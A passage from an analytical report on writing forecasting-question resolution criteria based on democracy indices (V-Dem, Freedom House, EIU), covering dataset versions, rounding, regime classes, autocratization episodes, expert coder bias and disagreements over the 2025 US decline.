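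### What a clause has to fix

A good clause names the dataset version, because the release year does not always identify it. V-Dem released four versions between January and June 2016. Since version numbers could change again by 2028, an author can instead specify the first version that contains a score for the year in question.

The clause should also name the file, because V-Dem can introduce errors when it converts its country-date data into yearly values. When V-Dem built the yearly file for version 11, in March 2021, it used the wrong method to summarize some variables, often taking the year's highest value where it should have taken the last. V-Dem did not have to recalculate the LDI, but the correction changed 24 values in the variable that sorts countries into regime categories. A question that depended on one of those values could have had a different answer afterward.

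"V-Dem's democracy score" could mean the LDI, the EDI or one of several other indices. The variable names v2x_libdem (the LDI) and v2x_polyarchy (the EDI) are unambiguous. The columns with exactly these names contain the best estimates, and columns with longer names contain the ends of the intervals.

Rounding matters because V-Dem's reports give scores to two decimal places and its data files give more. If a score drops from 0.79 to 0.74 in the reports, the unrounded drop could be anywhere from just over 0.04 to just under 0.06. Criteria should specify whether to round and, if so, whether to round the two scores or only the difference.

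Finally, the clause needs a cut-off date for corrections. Without one, someone could dispute an answer whenever V-Dem issued a correction, possibly years after forecasters had received their scores. V-Dem released version 11 and replaced it with version 11.1 in the same month. In 2019 it twice replaced files in version 9 without changing the version number, though only to fix labels, codebook entries and two variables on economic growth. Other errors stay in place for a year. Shortly before releasing version 14, V-Dem found that it had left some experts' test ratings in the data for eight countries, around years such as 1950 and 2000. It was too late to remove them, so V-Dem suggested that users check their results against version 13.

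A clause for the question about 2027 might read:

> The question resolves Yes if the unrounded v2x_libdem score for the United States is at least 0.050 lower for 2027 than for 2023. Both scores come from the yearly (Country-Year) file of the first V-Dem dataset version that includes 2027. If V-Dem issues a corrected file within 60 days of that version's release, that file replaces the original. Later corrections and versions do not affect the answer. If V-Dem changes the formula for the index, the question is annulled unless the same formula produced both scores.

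## Regime categories and autocratization episodes as yes-or-no triggers

"Will the United States cease to be a liberal democracy?" is an easier question to write than one about a fall of 0.050 in the LDI. V-Dem publishes a class for every country every year, so the question writer doesn't have to choose a baseline, and the headline makes sense to readers who have never heard of the index. In its data for 2025, V-Dem no longer classified the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, and Nord and colleagues list the change among the first findings of their 2026 report.

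A country's class still depends on its scores and on cut-offs that somebody chose. A country near a cut-off can change class because of a difference in score too small to mean anything.

### V-Dem's four classes

The classes come from Regimes of the World, a scheme that Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg published in 2018. It uses the EDI, the liberal component of the LDI, and a few individual indicators on the experts' scale from 0 to 4.

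| Class | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Everything required of an electoral democracy, a liberal component above 0.8, and scores above 3 for men's access to justice, women's access to justice, and transparent laws with predictable enforcement |
| Electoral democracy | An EDI above 0.5, and scores above 2 for free and fair elections and for multiparty elections |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the chief executive and the legislature, at least on paper, but a failure on one or more of the tests for electoral democracy |
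| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive or for the legislature |

These rules don't use the LDI, so a country with a higher LDI can be placed in a lower category. Canada's LDI for 2025 is 0.74 and Italy's is 0.64, but Italy is classified as a liberal democracy and Canada as an electoral one. Canada also has the higher EDI, and both countries' liberal components round to 0.87. Canada must have scored 3 or lower on at least one of the three indicators for justice and law, because it passes every other test.

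The United States failed a broader test, which requires a liberal component above 0.8. Its 2025 score was 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the error follows a bell curve, there is about a one in five chance that the true value is still above 0.8.

V-Dem publishes a second variable, v2x_regime_amb, for cases like this. It adds a plus sign if a country's credible intervals reach into the class above and a minus sign if they reach into the class below. The United States, Canada and Britain are electoral democracies with a plus. Nine of the 31 liberal democracies, including France and Italy, have a minus. About a quarter of the 179 countries have a plus or a minus.

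The same uncertainty affects global counts. For 2025, Nord's team counts 87 democracies (31 liberal and 56 electoral) and 92 autocracies (57 electoral and 35 closed). Because both groups include doubtful cases, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, and at 95 democracies would outnumber autocracies. Malaysia and Bosnia-Herzegovina both have an EDI that rounds to 0.50, but Malaysia counts as a democracy and Bosnia-Herzegovina as an autocracy.

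Reclassifying a single large country can also shift population figures substantially. Liberal democracies contain 7% of the world's people, and the share would be around 11% if the United States were still among them.

Question writers should name the variable, v2x_regime, rather than rely on the text of a report. One sentence in the 2026 report describes India as an electoral democracy since 2017, but the report's table lists it as an electoral autocracy. "V-Dem's official classification" would also be a poor description, because the project's steering committee endorses the main indices but not this classification.

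### Freedom House's statuses and the EIU's bands

Freedom House classifies countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It converts their scores for political rights and civil liberties into separate ratings from 1 (most free) to 7, and bases the category on those ratings rather than on two cutoffs in the total score out of 100.

| Band | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
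| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 0–5 | 0–7 |

The average of the two band numbers determines the status. Countries averaging 2.5 or less are Free, those from 3 to 5 are Partly Free, and those at 5.5 or more are Not Free. A country with a total of 65 (30 for political rights and 35 for civil liberties) is therefore Free, while one with a total of 72 (29 and 43) is Partly Free. Forecasters need both subtotals to judge how close a country is to changing status.

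India lost its Free status in this way in the 2021 edition. Its political rights score stayed at 34, but its civil liberties score fell from 37 to 33, which moved it from band 3 to band 4. A two-point fall would have left its status unchanged.

The EIU classifies countries by their total score alone, on a scale from 0 to 10. Countries above 8 are full democracies, those above 6 and up to 8 are flawed democracies, those above 4 and up to 6 are hybrid regimes, and the rest are authoritarian. The United States stopped being a full democracy when its score fell from 8.05 for 2015 to 7.98 for 2016. The entire drop came from a loss of half a mark on one indicator in the "functioning of government" category. The EIU attributed the change to declining public trust in government.

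### How the episode algorithm works

A country can decline a long way without changing class, and it can change class after hardly declining at all. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, therefore look for sustained movement in the EDI, wherever on the scale it happens. The rules for finding an autocratization episode, as Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set them out, amount to four steps:

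1. A fall in the EDI of at least 0.01 from one year to the next opens a potential episode. The score for the year before the fall becomes the baseline.
2. The potential episode continues until one of four things happens. The EDI rises by at least 0.03 in a single year, it rises by at least 0.10 over five years, five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01, or the country completes a transition to democracy.
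3. If the total fall from the baseline is at least 0.10, the episode counts. If not, the algorithm discards it.
4. The episode's first year is the year of the first fall. Its last year is the year of the last fall of at least 0.01 before the stopping condition.

The same rules with the signs reversed find episodes of democratization. Maerz's team chose the numbers by checking the results against the histories of particular countries. They let an episode continue through five years without much change because that is a typical electoral cycle. A country can therefore remain on the list of "autocratizing" countries for several years after its decline has paused. Greece is still on the list, although Nord and colleagues think its decline may have stopped two years ago.

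Here is an invented country:

| Year | EDI | Total fall since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.80 | – |
| 2027 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 2028 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 2029 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 2030 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 2031 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

When V-Dem publishes the 2030 score in March 2031, the dataset records no episode for the country, but the release a year later records one that began in 2027. An administrator who had to decide whether an episode had begun by the end of 2028 would answer No in 2029, 2030 and 2031, and Yes in 2032. If the EDI had instead risen by 0.04 to 0.78 in 2031, the potential episode would have closed and the dataset would never have included it.

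### Episodes that appear late, move or vanish

A country's decline can begin years before V-Dem lists it as autocratizing. V-Dem's 2026 report lists 44 autocratizing countries, ten of them new to the list, and none of the ten began declining in 2025. Cambodia's decline began in 2016, but the yearly falls were so small that they took a decade to add up to 0.10. Late additions also change the totals for past years. The count for 2021 has risen since V-Dem first published it and is now 50, the highest on record.

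Episodes can also end retroactively. The 2025 report listed Bangladesh and Tanzania as still autocratizing, but the 2026 report dates the end of both episodes to 2021. Sierra Leone and Sudan were also on the 2025 list, but their declines now fall just short of 0.10, so they no longer qualify. A question asking whether Sierra Leone was autocratizing in 2024 would have resolved Yes under the 2025 report and No under the 2026 report.

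Start dates also change. Maerz and her coauthors, using data up to 2019, dated the start of India's episode to 2002. The 2026 report dates the start of India's decline to 2009. Recalculated scores or changes to the rules could explain the shift, since V-Dem made small adjustments to its method for the 2026 release.

The "Episode Start" column in the 2026 report gives 2023 for the United States, but 2023 is the baseline year. Under the codebook's definition, the episode started in 2024.

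An author can remove most of this uncertainty by naming a release. Version 16.0 of the V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* software matches version 16 of the V-Dem dataset, and the institute keeps earlier releases available. It is also safer to ask whether a country is in an episode in a given year than to ask when the episode began, although Sierra Leone's case shows that the safer question still needs a named release.

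### The United States on the line

The US EDI fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025. V-Dem found only 163 larger one-year falls in its entire dataset, and the next-largest fall in 2025, in Georgia, was 0.08. The published US scores are rounded, so the unrounded fall is between 0.09 and 0.11 and may not have reached 0.10.

Even with rounded figures, a computer using ordinary floating-point arithmetic calculates 0.84 minus 0.74 as 0.09999999999999998, which is less than 0.10. The descriptions of the rule also differ slightly. The codebook requires a total change of at least 0.10, while the summary in the 2026 report uses "more than 0.1".

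Rounding doesn't affect the official classification, because the US decline began a year earlier. The algorithm opened an episode in 2024, which requires the EDI to have fallen by at least 0.01 that year. It fell by more than 0.09 in 2025, so the total decline is more than 0.10 however the scores are rounded. If the EDI had been flat in 2024, the baseline would have been the 2024 score, and whether the United States counted as autocratizing would have depended on the third decimal place.

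| Question about the United States in 2025 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was the EDI at least 0.10 lower than in 2024, using rounded scores? | Yes |
| Was it more than 0.10 lower, using rounded scores? | No |
| Was it at least 0.10 lower, using unrounded scores? | Depends on the third decimal |
| Was the country in an autocratization episode? | Yes |
| Did an episode begin in 2025? | No (2024) |
| Was the country a liberal democracy? | No |
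| Was it an electoral democracy without a plus sign? | No |

The choice of parameters matters for other countries too. The V-Dem Institute's function for finding episodes, *get_eps*, lets users change all five. V-Dem also uses lower thresholds for its Watchlist of countries that may soon qualify. Lowering the required total fall from 0.10 to 0.075 would raise the number of autocratizing countries from 44 to 52, and lowering it to 0.05 would raise the number to 68. Resolution criteria that say "autocratizing according to V-Dem's method" are therefore incomplete unless they also require the default settings.

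The algorithm uses V-Dem's best estimates and ignores their credible intervals. The 68% interval for the 2025 EDI runs from 0.69 to 0.79. If the 2024 score was exactly 0.84, that implies a fall of between 0.05 and 0.15, with about an even chance that the true fall was at least 0.10. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because mostly the same experts rated both years and some of their errors cancel out. A substantial decline is very likely, but it is much less certain that the decline reached 0.10, which is what would decide a question with this threshold.

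### What an episode predicts

Maerz's team found 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, and about 32% of those with a known outcome led to a transition between autocracy and democracy, in either direction. Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026) repeats the figure beside a chart that runs to 2025, but the figure only covers data up to 2019.

This is the wrong base rate for a democracy in decline, because the 680 episodes include democracies becoming more democratic and autocracies becoming more autocratic, neither of which could produce a transition. Maerz and colleagues found 84 completed episodes of decline that began in democracies, and 65 of them (77%) ended in democratic breakdown.

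The higher figure is also biased, because the dataset excludes declines that stopped before reaching 0.10. The current episodes look slightly better so far. Of the 44 autocratizing countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has broken down in 15 of them. But eight of the other 13 joined the list only this year or last, so their declines may continue for a long time.

Edgell and colleagues also define "breakdown" more strictly than a change of class. To guard against noise, they count a breakdown only if the country becomes a closed autocracy, holds a national election while it is an electoral autocracy, or remains an electoral autocracy for five years. Zambia became an electoral autocracy again in 2025 but has not held an election since, so by these rules its democracy has not yet broken down. A question asking whether Zambia's democracy had "ended" by 2025 could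 therefore resolve either way on data from the same institute.

### Noise and entrenchment

In a commentary printed in the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to both regime categories and autocratization episodes. They call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary and the start and end dates of episodes "in many respects arbitrary." They point out that countries can be very different within a category and nearly alike across categories. They prefer to compare every country's scores over a fixed period and to show the uncertainty.

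Maerz's team keeps the categories because a change of 0.05 looks the same on a continuous scale in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, as in Denmark, which scored 0.90, though it hardly means the same thing. Some class boundaries also correspond to events that people can see. For example, a fall from 0.31 to 0.24 does not show that a country has stopped holding multiparty elections. The case for categories is stronger for questions about power concentration, because no point on the EDI marks where a government has become too secure to remove.

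V-Dem's categories do not mark that point either. Mauritius became an electoral autocracy in 2023, but its voters changed the government in 2024, and it was a democracy again in 2025. Nord's team reports that about 70% of autocratization episodes in the current global wave have been reversed. A country's move into an autocratic category is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment, and a move out of the liberal democracy category is even weaker evidence.

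Episodes can be even more misleading, because they measure change in a country's score. Russia's and Türkiye's episodes ended once their rulers had established stable autocracies and the scores had stopped falling. A question about whether a country will be in an autocratization episode in 2035 could well resolve No if its leaders have entrenched themselves by 2029.

Duration is a better guide. A question writer could ask whether V-Dem will class a country as an autocracy, without the plus sign that marks a possible democracy, for each of the eight years up to 2035. A brief crossing caused by noise would not be enough, and eight years would usually include at least one election that the opposition lost or the government failed to hold. The drawback is a long wait, and a takeover in 2030 would come too late to count. The test also would not help with Hadshar's hidden takeover, after which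 V-Dem would probably still class the country as a liberal democracy.

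## Are the expert coders biased?

V-Dem's measurement model can correct for one strict expert among lenient ones, but probably not for all of them becoming stricter at once, because it compares experts with each other and assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If experts rate countries more harshly in 2035 than they did in 2026, a country's score will fall even if its government hasn't changed. Political scientists have argued since 2023 about whether experts have already become stricter.

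### Counting instead of judging

Little and Meng (2023) started the argument in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* by using facts that researchers can count or look up instead of expert ratings. They call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote is objective by this definition, unlike whether an election was "free and fair".

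They reasoned that rulers ban rivals and bully the press in order to stay in office. If more rulers were getting away with this, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. They found little sign of such a decline in losses in their data, which mostly run from 1980 to 2020 or 2021.

| What they counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| How often ruling parties lose elections | Roughly constant since the late 1990s |
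| Winners' shares of votes and seats | Generally falling |
| Whether several parties can legally compete (0 to 1) | Up from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders evading term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 opportunities, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators into a single objective index, leaving out the figures on journalists and on evasion of term limits. In 2020 its world average was close to its highest level ever, while the average V-Dem EDI and Freedom House scores had declined modestly. If countries are weighted by population, the objective index also declines, starting in about 2018, but India and China account for that decline.

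They offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that coders' standards have drifted. If all coders share a bias that changes over time, then:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

News coverage could cause such a drift. The *New York Times* used the phrases "democratic backsliding" and "democratic erosion" far more often in the late 2010s than before, and coders who read more about abuses may notice more of them or judge the same act more severely. The second explanation is that leaders now undermine democracy in ways too subtle to count. Little and Meng doubt that this accounts for the whole gap, because if leaders had become better at subverting democracy, they should be winning more elections.

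Little and Meng acknowledge a weakness in that inference, which is that incumbents might have cheated more but also governed worse, and so lost about as often as before. They also don't deny that particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have declined. Their claim is about the world average and about who has to provide the evidence.

### What the counts leave out

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied that the counts miss the places where democracy now erodes, such as the courts, the press and civil society. They also checked individual countries' scores on the objective index. China, a one-party state, scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, largely because its constitution limited leaders' terms. Türkiye's highest score is for 1980, the year the army seized power.

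Freedom House made a similar point about journalists. Independent Russian media now operate only from abroad, but the press would look freer by a count of murdered journalists, which fell from 31 before 2010 to six afterward. Most of the decline Freedom House reports is in civil liberties. Its indicators for elections have hardly moved since the mid-2000s, so on elections its experts roughly agree with Little and Meng's counts.

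In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng answered that they never meant their index to score individual countries. This defense is reasonable up to a point, since a measure can be wrong about China every year and still show the correct world trend if its errors stay the same. But Knutsen and colleagues found that the objective data are more often missing for countries whose EDI is falling, so the errors may not stay the same. At least three of the twelve indicators were missing in 43% of country-years.

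Little and Meng also pointed out that none of their critics disputed the finding on elections. If leaders have weakened people's rights, it is unclear why they are not staying in power longer. Perhaps voters punish them for trying. Another team used different objective data and a more sophisticated method, and found almost the same trend as Little and Meng. That team described the trend as evidence of backsliding, while Little and Meng considered the change well within the margin of error.

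A count of lost elections is an appealing measure for questions about entrenchment, since an entrenched ruler can't lose, but it wouldn't detect Hadshar's hidden takeover, in which ruling parties could go on losing elections. Someone would have to judge whether such a takeover had happened.

### Searching for pessimism among the experts

Psychological biases may make experts too pessimistic. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, lists three: people overestimate the likelihood of events that are easy to picture, forget how often nothing follows a familiar warning sign, and give bad news more weight than good. He notes that the number of democracies rose by 35 in the ten years after the French writer Jean-François Revel published *How Democracies Perish* in 1984. Treisman offers these biases as hypotheses and presents no evidence that they affect ratings.

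Knutsen and colleagues looked for such effects in V-Dem's data. General pessimism among coders should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the EDI fell significantly in only 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. The declines also varied by topic, and were much more common in freedom of expression than in the quality of elections. This is good evidence against a large shared bias but weaker evidence against a small one, which could lower the world average without producing a significant fall in any single country.

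They also checked whether experts had lowered their old marks. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any between the 2019 and 2023 releases, and those who did showed no tendency toward pessimism. However, drift in the experts' standards would produce the same result. If their standards rise and they leave their old marks alone, the early part of a series reflects a lower standard than the recent part.

Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge past and present by the same standard. Comparing their ratings for 2012 with those other experts gave at the time would be close to a direct test of drift.

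Evidence from outside V-Dem comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who have surveyed American academics and the American public about democracy since 2017. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) used 19 waves of these surveys in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*. Most of these researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, and they admit that if experts are too alarmed, "we might be a part of it."

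The researchers found no sign that the most engaged experts are the most pessimistic. Frequent survey respondents rated US democracy about the same as occasional ones did. In October 2022, academics who never used Twitter gave the country 65 out of 100, those who used it but didn't regularly post about American democracy gave it 68, and those who posted about American democracy weekly gave it 66. In 2023, the researchers asked 544 academics about V-Dem. Those whom V-Dem had invited to code gave higher average ratings than the rest for 12 of 13 countries, although only 60 had received an invitation and most of the differences were not significant.

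The academics were also more positive than the public, by about ten points. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) found that experts still rated US democracy higher than the public did in July 2026, at 60 compared with 52. The experts' average had dropped from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025 before partly recovering, so their ratings can rise as well as fall.

These comparisons show that V-Dem's coders are not unusually pessimistic for political scientists. They can't show whether political scientists as a whole have become too pessimistic, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, Bright Line Watch only partly corroborates V-Dem's steep drop for the United States in 2025. Members of the two panels belong to the same profession, follow the same news, and may share political leanings. Across 30 specific democratic standards, the academics'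 assessments correlate at about 0.8 with those of Democrats in the public sample and have moved far from those of Republicans.

The evidence of pessimism is clearer when experts predict events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little worked with Bright Line Watch to compare experts' forecasts of 82 events with what happened. The researchers classed 73 of the events as plainly bad for democracy. According to Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025), the experts gave bad events higher probabilities than the outcomes justified, but their combined forecasts were "remarkably accurate" after a correction for pessimism. Predicting a crisis is a different task from rating a court system, but the success of the correction suggests that the experts' pessimism was fairly steady, which is less harmful than pessimism that varies.

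### The restaurant experiment

The closest thing to a direct test comes from V-Dem itself. In 2024, 334 of its experts, about a fifth of those eligible, answered a short optional survey after their usual coding. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, asked them how democracy had changed over the past decade, worldwide and in the country they knew best. They also asked whether restaurants in that country had become better or worse.

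The researchers randomized the order of the questions, so about half the experts considered world democracy first and the others first answered the two questions about their own country. If pessimism about the world affects judgments about a single country, the first group should describe their own country's trend more negatively. The researchers used the restaurant question to test whether the effect extended to a topic unrelated to democracy. On the scale, 0 means everyone saw a substantial decline, 0.5 corresponds to no change, and 1 means everyone saw a substantial improvement.

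| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference was statistically significant for restaurants but not for democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about world democracy can make experts gloomier about local matters in general, but not about the subject they know best.

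The data support this only weakly. The two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that experts protect their judgments of democracy better than their judgments of restaurants. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. If the true effect on democracy had been 0.05, equivalent to one expert in five moving down one step on the five-point answer scale, the experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

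A larger problem is that the experiment reminded experts of a belief they already held. Of those surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline further. If years of bad news had already made them more pessimistic about their own countries, both groups would have been affected equally, and changing the order of the questions would not have revealed the effect. Marquardt and colleagues accept that the treatment may have been weak, but note that it was strong enough to affect the restaurant ratings.

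The experts also chose whether to take part. Those who studied declining countries or had recorded larger declines were no more likely to take part, but nobody can check whether participants differed from the other experts in attitudes that V-Dem never recorded. Finally, the researchers belong to the project whose data they were testing, though they registered most of their analyses in advance and took comments on the design from Little and Meng.

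They then compared the survey answers with the ratings the same experts had given for 2012 and 2023. Experts' views of their own country predicted their ratings better than their views of the world did, which is reassuring. The real experts were pessimistic about the world, so the researchers also estimated how an equally optimistic pool would have rated the LDI's indicators. As a fraction of an indicator's full range, the typical predicted change was −0.03 for experts like the real ones and +0.04 for the optimists.

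Marquardt and colleagues regard this gap as minor, and it is small compared with the differences between countries. But the average change in the real marks was also only −0.03. If pessimism about the world caused the whole gap, experts with a neutral outlook would have recorded almost no average decline. Pessimism probably didn't cause the whole gap, because experts who see their own country declining may assume that the rest of the world is declining too. The analysis can't separate the two directions of influence.

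### Can anyone else provide an objective score?

One possible remedy is to have a language model score the countries instead. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, answer 53 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries, for less than €150. Where human experts agreed with each other, the models matched them closely. In harder cases, GPT-4o tended to score countries lower than the experts did, and Llama tended to score them higher. Averaged over all questions, GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points below the experts and Llama 0.5 points above, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 3 or 4.

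Llama gave 97% of countries higher democracy scores than the experts did. Such a consistent bias would barely distort comparisons over time if the same model scored every year. But developers retire models, and switching from GPT-4o to Llama halfway through a series would have made the world look suddenly more democratic.

The philosopher of science Sharon Crasnow questions whether "objective" should mean free of judgment. Her paper *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025) compares measuring democracy with the history of measuring temperature. Scientists could not check the first thermometers against a known true temperature, so they improved their instruments and theories together until the two fitted. On her account, a democracy measure is objective to the extent that it fits with theory, other findings and its uses in research.

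Crasnow's argument weakens the case for judging everything else against turnover in office. It is less useful for assessing drift in coders' standards, since a small shared shift need not conflict with any established theory about democracy. She says her account does not vindicate V-Dem or settle whether democracy is declining.

### Constant and drifting bias in a forecasting question

For someone writing a forecasting question, a change in the experts' bias matters more than the bias itself. The table shows how different biases would affect the answer to "Will this country's LDI be at least 0.05 lower for 2035 than for 2026?" for an imagined country whose true score in 2026 is 0.80.

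| True score in 2035 | Bias in 2026 | Bias in 2035 | Published scores | Published fall | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | None | None | 0.80 to 0.77 | 0.03 | No |
| 0.77 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.76 to 0.73 | 0.03 | No |
| 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.79 to 0.73 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.76 to 0.73 | 0.03 | No |

A constant bias cancels out, as in the second row. In the third row, coders become stricter and the question wrongly resolves Yes. In the fourth, they become more lenient, perhaps because they have grown used to conditions that once shocked them, and the question wrongly resolves No despite a real fall of 0.06.

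A consistent bias does not quite cancel out, because V-Dem multiplies some components together. If a country's EDI falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while its liberal component stays at 0.90, its LDI falls by 0.094. If coders consistently mark the liberal component 0.05 too low, the LDI falls by 0.090 instead, a difference that would rarely affect an answer.

Even a constant bias can change the answer to a question about a level. If a question asks whether a score will be below 0.60, a bias of −0.04 lowers a true score of 0.62 to 0.58, and the question resolves Yes.

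Experts gave the underlying ratings in different years, possibly by different standards, so taking both scores from the same dataset version does not remove drift. The credible intervals do not reveal the drift either if the experts' standards shifted together, because the experts would still agree with each other.

Any shared bias is probably small. Both sides of the debate agree that the world average fell only slightly, so bias can't have lowered it by much more than that unless the world was really becoming more democratic. Drift is a serious concern for a threshold of a few hundredths over a decade. It can't explain a drop as large and sudden as the US one in 2025, though a change of mood among experts on the United States could have contributed.

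A question writer could try to subtract the drift by comparing the country with similar ones. If its score falls by 0.06 and the average score of similar countries falls by 0.03, the country has lost 0.03 more than its peers, and any bias that all their coders share cancels out. But the comparison also removes any real decline the countries share. If AI weakened democracy in many rich countries at once, this correction would remove the effect the question was about.

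### Coders who worry about AI

Experts' beliefs about AI could also cause scores to drift. An expert who becomes convinced that a few AI companies now control what voters read might lower a country's score for media bias, even if its newspapers and broadcasters had not changed. If more experts came to believe this each year, scores would fall gradually in many countries, and the resolution of a question about AI and democracy would depend partly on the experts' opinions about AI.

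This is only a possibility. Marquardt and colleagues asked experts about world democracy, not AI, and neither Knutsen and colleagues nor Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested for this bias. It could also run in the opposite direction if experts who like AI overlook how it affects politics.

A lower mark would not necessarily be a mistake, either. In Hadshar's scenario, the suspicious coders would be right, and they might be the only ones to notice the takeover. But their marks alone would not show whether they had detected a takeover or imagined one. V-Dem already asks its experts how strongly they support free markets and liberal democracy. It could also ask for their views on AI and check whether experts with different views mark the same country differently.

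## When the indices disagree

Using several indices makes a question less dependent on the biases of any one group of experts, but the indices often disagree. For 2025, V-Dem lowered the US score on its LDI by 24%, while Freedom House lowered its US score by about 4% and the EIU by about 3%. The United States left the EIU's top category in 2016 and V-Dem's in 2025, but Freedom House still rates it Free. Whether the United States has lost its top rating therefore depends on the source, and a question that names several sources needs a rule for combining them.

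### Three series for one country

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares the three US series from 2005 to 2025. The scores changed little in the early years. Freedom House's score stayed at 93 or 94 through 2012, the LDI rose from 0.79 to 0.85 by 2008, and the EIU's score fell from 8.22 for 2006 to 8.18 for 2010.

The table shows the later years. Bold type marks a fall larger than the average size of the index's yearly changes, up or down, from 2011 to 2025. That average is 1 point for Freedom House, 0.028 for the LDI and 0.035 for the EIU.

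| Year | Freedom House (0–100) | V-Dem LDI (0–1) | EIU (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 94 | 0.85 | 8.18 |
| 2011 | 93 | 0.85 | **8.11** |
| 2012 | 93 | 0.84 | 8.11 |
| 2013 | 92 | 0.85 | 8.11 |
| 2014 | 92 | 0.85 | 8.11 |
| 2015 | **90** | 0.85 | **8.05** |
| 2016 | 89 | 0.83 | **7.98** |
| 2017 | **86** | **0.75** | 7.98 |
| 2018 | 86 | 0.74 | 7.96 |
| 2019 | 86 | 0.74 | 7.96 |
| 2020 | **83** | 0.73 | **7.92** |
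| 2021 | 83 | 0.76 | **7.85** |
| 2022 | 83 | 0.77 | 7.85 |
| 2023 | 83 | 0.79 | 7.85 |
| 2024 | 84 | **0.75** | 7.85 |
| 2025 | **81** | **0.57** | **7.65** |

The indices sometimes moved in opposite directions. In 2021 the LDI rose by 0.03 while the EIU's score fell, and in 2024 the LDI fell by 0.04 while Freedom House's score rose by one point.

The indices agree about 2025 more than they appear to in percentage terms. V-Dem's LDI fell by 6.4 times its usual yearly change, the EIU's score by 5.7 times and Freedom House's by 3 times. The EIU's drop was only 0.20, but its score hadn't changed in eight of the previous 14 years, so the drop was nearly as unusual as V-Dem's.

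### Why the scores differ

The publishers gave similar reasons for lowering the US score. Freedom House (2026) cited legislative dysfunction, executive dominance, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) blamed a less transparent government, a less effective civil service and damage to civil liberties, and credited the courts with limiting the decline. V-Dem's experts also saw less damage to the courts than to Congress, and Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

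Much of the difference in size comes from how each index turns such judgments into a number. The LDI partly multiplies its electoral and liberal scores, so declines in the two compound. A plain average of them would have fallen by about 0.12 instead of 0.18. The EIU only adds and averages. Its US score for the functioning of government dropped from 6.43 to 5.71, equivalent to losing one mark out of 14. Losing another half a mark for civil liberties would bring the fall in the total score to 0.20, so a net loss of one and a half marks out of 60 would account for the EIU's whole decline.

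The indices also measure different things. The EIU bases a fifth of its total score on political participation, and US turnout in 2024 was 64%, the second-highest for a presidential election in over a century. High turnout does not raise a country's LDI score. Elections explain little of the disagreement about 2025, because V-Dem carried over its 2024 election ratings and the EIU left its North American average for elections unchanged. But the EIU warned about partisan redistricting in Texas and California, so the indices could diverge more once V-Dem's experts have rated the 2026 midterms.

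Finally, the indices rely on different people's judgments, and even contributors to the same index may disagree. Joshua Kurlantzick wrote Freedom House's latest reports on Brunei, Bhutan, Cambodia and Laos, but in the Council on Foreign Relations' *As Democracy Falters Worldwide, Authoritarians are Winning* (2026) he called Freedom House's lead essay "too sanguine" about democracy's future.

The top categories also differ in size. Freedom House rates 88 countries Free, while V-Dem counts 31 liberal democracies. The EIU's group of full democracies is probably even smaller, since France, ranked 26th, is only just inside it. Leaving Freedom House's top category is therefore much more significant than leaving either of the others. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 32 points out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. The country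 would have to lose at least nine more points to become Partly Free, which would take three more years of losses like 2025's.

### Canada and the world

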